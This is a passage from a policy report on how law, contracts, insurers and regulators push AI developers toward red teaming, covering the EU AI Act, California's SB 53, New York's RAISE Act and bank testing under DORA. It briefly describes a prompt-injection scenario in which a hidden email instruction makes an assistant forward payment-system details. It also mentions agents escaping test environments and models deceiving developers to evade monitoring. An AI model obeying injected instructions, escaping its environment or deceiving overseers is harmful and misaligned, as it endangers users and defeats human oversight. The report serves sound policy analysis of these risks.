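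In a negligence case, a red-team report could help either side. If the email assistant's seller found a weakness in March and repaired it in April, the report would be good evidence of care. If the seller did nothing, the same report would prove that it knew about the weakness. Lawyers might therefore advise a company to test less or write less down, but a court could treat the failure to test as negligent. Published standards affect that risk, since judges and juries often consider what a careful company in the same industry would have done.

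### Buyers and insurers

A buyer can make red teaming a condition of a contract without having to persuade a court or regulator. The bank considering the email assistant could refuse to sign until the seller accepts a month of independent testing, a limit on successful attacks and a retest after each major update. If the seller later skips a retest, the bank only has to prove that the contract required one, not that the seller misled it or that anyone attacked the product.

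Small customers rarely have this much influence. A shop with five employees will probably have to accept the seller's standard terms, which may limit what it can recover. A government or a large bank could help smaller buyers by publishing the terms it negotiated, or by requiring the seller to give every customer the same test report.

Large buyers don't always ask for stronger safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, but Anthropic refused and lost the contract. A company that depended more heavily on one customer might have agreed.

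Insurers have a financial reason to care whether testing works. Suppose an insurer expects a 2% chance each year that an attack through the email assistant will cost a customer $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If red teaming and repairs cut the chance to 1%, the insurer could lower the premium by up to $50,000, which is more than the cost of a $30,000 exercise. The insurer could also ask for the findings before offering cover, and try to cancel the policy if the seller lied about them.

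The calculation requires a good estimate of the 2%, but insurers have only a few years of AI losses to base it on. Customers who use the same model also face the same attacks. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect about 20 claims in an average year, but one new prompt injection could produce hundreds in a week. The insurer might respond by excluding AI from its policies, and the seller could then no longer earn a discount. Insurance is also poorly suited to the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks address, because the damage could be more than the insurer could pay.

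### Reputation

Reputational pressure is the easiest kind to apply, and it affects companies that have no contract with the critic, but its effects are hard to measure. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index between two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but there is no evidence that either company was responding to its previous grade. The institute notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests the law had at least some influence.

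Companies also get bad publicity for the failures that people can see, so one that publishes a critical red-team report may get worse headlines than a rival that publishes none. Wang and colleagues' method partly corrects this by giving a company that stays silent a score of zero. They recommend that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, though they don't treat the page as proof that the company has kept them.

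### Do enforced promises become smaller?

If regulators punish companies for breaking published promises, companies may publish fewer of them. Suppose one seller promises 300 hours of independent red teaming before each release and does 280. Its rival promises "appropriate testing" and does ten hours. The first seller did far more testing, but a customer or regulator could more easily accuse it of breaking its promise.

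The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. These changes came before California's suit and the FTC's subpoenas, since the institute's evidence ends in early June and Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February. Some of the companies blamed competition, saying they would pause only if rivals did too. They may also have worried about future lawsuits, but the changes are at least as consistent with pledges that became expensive to keep and that nobody enforced.

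The law also treats a plan differently from a statement of fact. A company that says a red team tested its product when none did has made a false claim, but a company that intends to commission a red team, changes its mind and announces the change has not necessarily deceived anyone. Regulators could concentrate on false claims about completed tests and on companies that keep advertising a policy after they stop following it. That would leave companies free to make ambitious plans and revise them openly.

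Negligence and public nuisance law apply whatever a seller has published, even if it promises only "appropriate testing". The seller would also face a bank's questionnaire or an insurer's application form. If banks and insurers ask every company the same questions about its red team, a vague answer could lose the seller a sale or raise its premium. Enforcing promises is most likely to discourage companies from making them where they lose nothing by staying silent.

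## Which laws require red teaming, and do they rely on standards?

Consumer law and negligence law apply to every company, but neither requires a specific test. A few newer laws come closer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to attack those models and document the results, though the standards it depends on are mostly unfinished. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but let them choose the tests. The strictest duty is in finance, where EU rules that grew out of an agreed method require selected banks to let a red team attack their live systems for weeks.

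### Article 55 of the AI Act

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing.

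Developers of these models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

Article 55 does not specify who should carry out the attacks, how long they should last or what result is good enough. The term "red teaming" appears only in an annex on documentation, as an example of the adversarial testing that a developer should describe. The annex refers to "internal and/or external" testing, so a developer could argue that testing by its own staff is enough. The reference to standardised protocols is premature, since MLCommons has an early method for one kind of jailbreak and ISO/IEC has barely started its specification on red teaming.

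The seller of the email assistant has no duty under Article 55 if it buys its model from someone else. Article 55 requires the model's developer to test the model, but it doesn't require anyone to test what happens once the model can read a manager's mailbox and send files.

That would change if the seller marketed the assistant for sorting job applications. The AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk systems, which need protection against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. Their developers must also test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is the closest AI law comes to requiring a company to write down its pass mark before testing, though the company still chooses the mark. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. According to Help Net Security's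 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission in July 2025, specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

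A developer that signs the Code promises to do the following:

- Evaluate the model for each systemic risk, using methods such as red teaming, benchmarks and studies of how much the model helps people do harm.
- Make its safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and attempts to train them away.
- Have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model as well.
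- Define in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a release only if the risks are acceptable.

The Code also covers attacks on the company. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, lists regular outside security reviews, frequent red teaming to find gaps in networks and buildings, and bug bounties for software. These measures add to several frontier safety frameworks, in which companies promise to protect a model's files but don't name a test of that protection.

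The promise to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. A developer may skip them if it can show that its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the second could become common, because few organisations can test a frontier model and many of those already work for developers.

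The Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, as most company frameworks do. Unlike those frameworks, it requires signatories to have a rule for stopping a release and to explain that rule to a regulator.

Signing is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

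### Three ways to show compliance

A developer can show that it meets Article 55 by following the Code, but only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard for these duties. A developer that follows the standard would then be presumed to conform with the duties it covers. A developer that uses neither, such as Meta, has to convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

No harmonised standard covers Article 55 yet. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards on ten subjects, but it limited the request to high-risk systems. Of the ten, robustness and cybersecurity are the most useful to a red team. ETSI's baseline on AI security is a European Standard but not a harmonised one, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

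The missing standards have already delayed the law. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the aim was to have "standards, specifications and guidelines" ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of the committee drafting the standards expected them to make compliance clearer but no easier, and advised relieved companies to keep preparing.

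Drafting was still under way in late November 2026. That month the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Because these standards will have more legal force than anything CoSAI or the Frontier Model Forum publishes, outsiders have good reason to want to know who proposed a requirement and who had it removed.

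### How the EU enforces the duty

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Its powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026. Before then, it relied on providers' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

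The AI Office can now demand access and run its own tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how:

- The Commission may require access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, up to everything the developer's employees can use.
- It may order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do.
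- It may appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the past 12 months.
- In an emergency, it may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

These powers go further than any of the voluntary arrangements for embedded evaluators. The developer does not choose the testers and can't watch what they try. The Commission must take past contracts into account, but it could still appoint experts who have worked for developers.

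The emergency power also has an advantage over the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, because developers can read the conditions for using it beforehand. It could still be just as disruptive.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and legal representatives, but this power does not mention Article 55, which requires adversarial testing. The Commission may also order new safeguards against systemic risks if its own evaluation raises serious concerns. If a developer skipped adversarial testing, the Commission might therefore find it easier to fine the company than to order the test.

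The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. Refusing access for an evaluation and giving misleading information are each an offence in itself. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the developer's commitments under the Code.

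### The first questions to developers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says these questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that about ten companies received the safety questions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. The Commission also sent them guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation.

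Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it, and an explanatory recital allows for "internal or independent external testing". The promise to use external testers comes from the Code. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), however, Virkkunen says that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. Whether the duty comes from the Act or the Code makes little difference to a signatory, but Meta could argue that a strong in-house team satisfies the law.

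The Commission is also still deciding who qualifies as an external evaluator. In June, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the independence and skills that evaluators should have, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). It is awkward to ask companies about evaluations before settling these criteria, but waiting for a finished standard would have delayed those questions for years.

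In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests.

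Politics may affect enforcement. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". President Trump had recently threatened the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. If the Commission fined an American developer for weak red teaming, it would have to expect a similar response.

### California's SB 53

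California adopted SB 53 after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 followed from that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as filling a gap left by Congress. Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force since 1 January 2026.

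The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), never mentions red teaming or adversarial testing. Each of these companies must instead publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Among them are:

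- incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- reviewing its safeguards before it decides to release a model
- using third parties to assess both the risks and the safeguards.

With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card.

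SB 53 requires a company to explain how it uses standards, but not to follow any particular one. A developer could write that it has reviewed the existing standards and found none suitable for red teaming frontier models, which would be close to the truth. If ISO/IEC finishes its specification, developers would need to explain whether and how they use it, and the state could hold a developer to any claim that it follows the specification.

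SB 53 penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" by up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. It also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Guidance full of "should" could therefore become binding on a developer that writes it into its framework, without any legislature voting on the guidance.

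SB 53 lets the company change its framework, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The company could therefore replace an outside red team with an internal one and still comply. Having to justify the change publicly is some deterrent, and it gives customers and journalists a dated record of what the company dropped.

SB 53 is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must report that a model deceived them to get around their monitoring only if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face might not have met either definition. A $1 million penalty is also small for these companies,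 at 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion.

Employee reports may do more than the penalty to enforce SB 53. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has violated it. These employees are the most likely to know if a red-team exercise described in their employer's framework never took place.

### New York, and the federal response

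New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that it was similar to SB 53. The bill was stricter in some ways. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation.

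Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes lowered the penalties and removed the ban on release. The act remains tougher than SB 53 in two respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office will oversee them. The office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the cybersecurity of banks and insurers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

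| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Adversarial testing | Compulsory, with few details | Not mentioned | No set method |
| Outside testers | Promised by developers that sign the Code | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach |
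| Role of standards | A harmonised standard would bring a presumption of conformity | Developer explains how it uses them | Similar to California |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

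The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress acts. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. The law also allows California to let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal text.

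### Amodei's proposal and "regulatory capture"

Some developers now want Congress to go further than either state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block training that was too risky. Amodei does not support a general pause.

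Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the action against Fable 5, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Testing a frontier model costs roughly the same whether its developer earns $1 billion or $50 billion a year, so a compulsory test would be a greater burden on the smaller company. Anthropic already has METR's evaluators in place, so the rule would change little for it. Sacks did not mention that a legal duty to hire outside testers would also create demand for the evaluation capacity that Anthropic is building with Accenture.

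These are good reasons not to let Anthropic draft the law, but weaker reasons to have no law. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt start-ups. An independent body could approve the testers and write the rules of the exercise, so no developer could shape the rules to suit its own methods. It would also be strange for a company seeking only to protect itself to propose giving the government power over its training runs five months after that government forced its main product off the market.

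The objection is strongest where nobody has agreed on what a proper test involves. If a law required "outside testing" without defining it, regulators would probably copy the methods of the companies that already do such testing. Financial regulators faced a similar problem a decade ago.

### How banks came to have compulsory red teams

The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 because supervisors could learn little from ordinary penetration tests about how a bank would cope with a skilled and patient attacker. In a CBEST exercise, one firm studies who is likely to attack the bank and how. A second firm then imitates those attacks on the bank's live systems. Both firms need accreditation from CREST, an industry body that examines security testers. Supervisors choose which banks should take part, and they see the results. The Bank of England publishes the weaknesses that the tests commonly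 find, without naming the banks.

The Dutch central bank developed a similar scheme, and in 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a common framework for such tests that countries could choose to adopt. One of its aims was to let a bank operating in several countries take a single test that all its supervisors would accept.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, then made the tests compulsory. Supervisors select the banks, insurers and other firms whose failure would matter most, and each must undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years. The detailed rules follow TIBER-EU, which the ECB updated to match. Legislators therefore relied on a voluntary method that had already been in use for years, whereas with the AI Act the legislation came first.

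### One test from start to finish

Suppose the bank that bought the email assistant is due for a test under DORA. It would go roughly as follows.

1. The supervisor notifies the bank. A small control team of senior staff manages the test, and keeps it secret from the people who defend the bank's systems.
2. The control team lists the functions that the bank can't do without, such as payments, and the systems behind them. The supervisor approves this scope.
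3. A threat intelligence firm researches the bank and its likely attackers, and proposes scenarios. The control team chooses at least three. In one of them, criminals hide instructions in an email so that the assistant forwards messages containing details of the payment system.
4. The red team attacks the live systems for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can help, for example by giving it an ordinary employee's account, so that the later stages of the attack still get a test.
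5. The red team reports within four weeks. Only now do the defenders learn that there was a test. They compare its report with their own records and write a report of their own, and the two sides replay the attack together.
6. The bank sends the supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them, with the causes, the deadlines and the people responsible.
7. The supervisor issues an attestation, which supervisors in other EU countries accept.

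If the testers fail to break in, the control team can give them an account so that the inner defences are still tested. The bank then learns that its outer defences stopped this team and what would happen if another team got past them.

The attestation confirms only that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, so a bank that failed to stop the attackers in all three scenarios can receive the same document as one that caught them on the first day. DORA sets no pass mark and relies on a supervisor who has seen the findings, knows the bank and can keep asking about a repair until the bank has made it.

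DORA may also be the law most likely to lead to a real red team testing the email assistant. When a supplier supports one of a bank's critical functions, its contract must require it to cooperate in these tests. The assistant's seller has no duty to red-team it under Article 55 or SB 53, but a bank's testers could still attack it under DORA.

### What carries over to AI

DORA's rules for testers would transfer most easily to AI. They require testers to have suitable expertise, insurance, and either certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct. The largest eurozone banks must always hire external testers, while other firms may use their own staff but need an outside team for every third test. Banks still choose and pay their testers, which creates the same conflict of interest that AI evaluators face, but a tester that was too lenient would still have to satisfy the supervisor. The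 AI Office could build on its workshop on evaluators to write similar rules. Finding examiners would be harder. CREST could draw on a large profession when it began testing people's skills, but far fewer people have red-teamed a frontier model.

A supervisor who sees red-team findings is as valuable for AI as for banking. The AI Office can already request these findings. It has about ten companies on its list for safety questions, so it could track each developer's unresolved weaknesses much as a bank supervisor does. It could also publish common failures without naming companies, as the Bank of England does. This would give standards committees some of the evidence they now lack because findings are confidential.

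Bank red-teaming methods carry over less well to language models. Bank red teams use techniques that security professionals have catalogued for decades, and a bank can usually fix the weaknesses they find. Many weaknesses in language models cannot be fixed, so a supervisor would have to decide how much of the problem to tolerate, without an agreed way to measure what remains.

DORA's testing schedule is also too slow for AI. A test can take most of a year and happens every three years, while Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. An AI version would need a short test for each release and a longer test of what changes more slowly, such as the company's monitoring and the security of its model weights.

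Banking law and AI law differ most in who supervises companies. Every bank in the EU has a supervisor, even those too small for these tests. In AI law, only general-purpose models have anything similar, and only in Europe. California's Attorney General can sue a developer after it breaks a promise, but has no staff who follow its testing from month to month. Thousands of companies sell products built on other companies' models, and no authority is likely to ask them for a red-team report unless one of their customers is a bank with the right contract.
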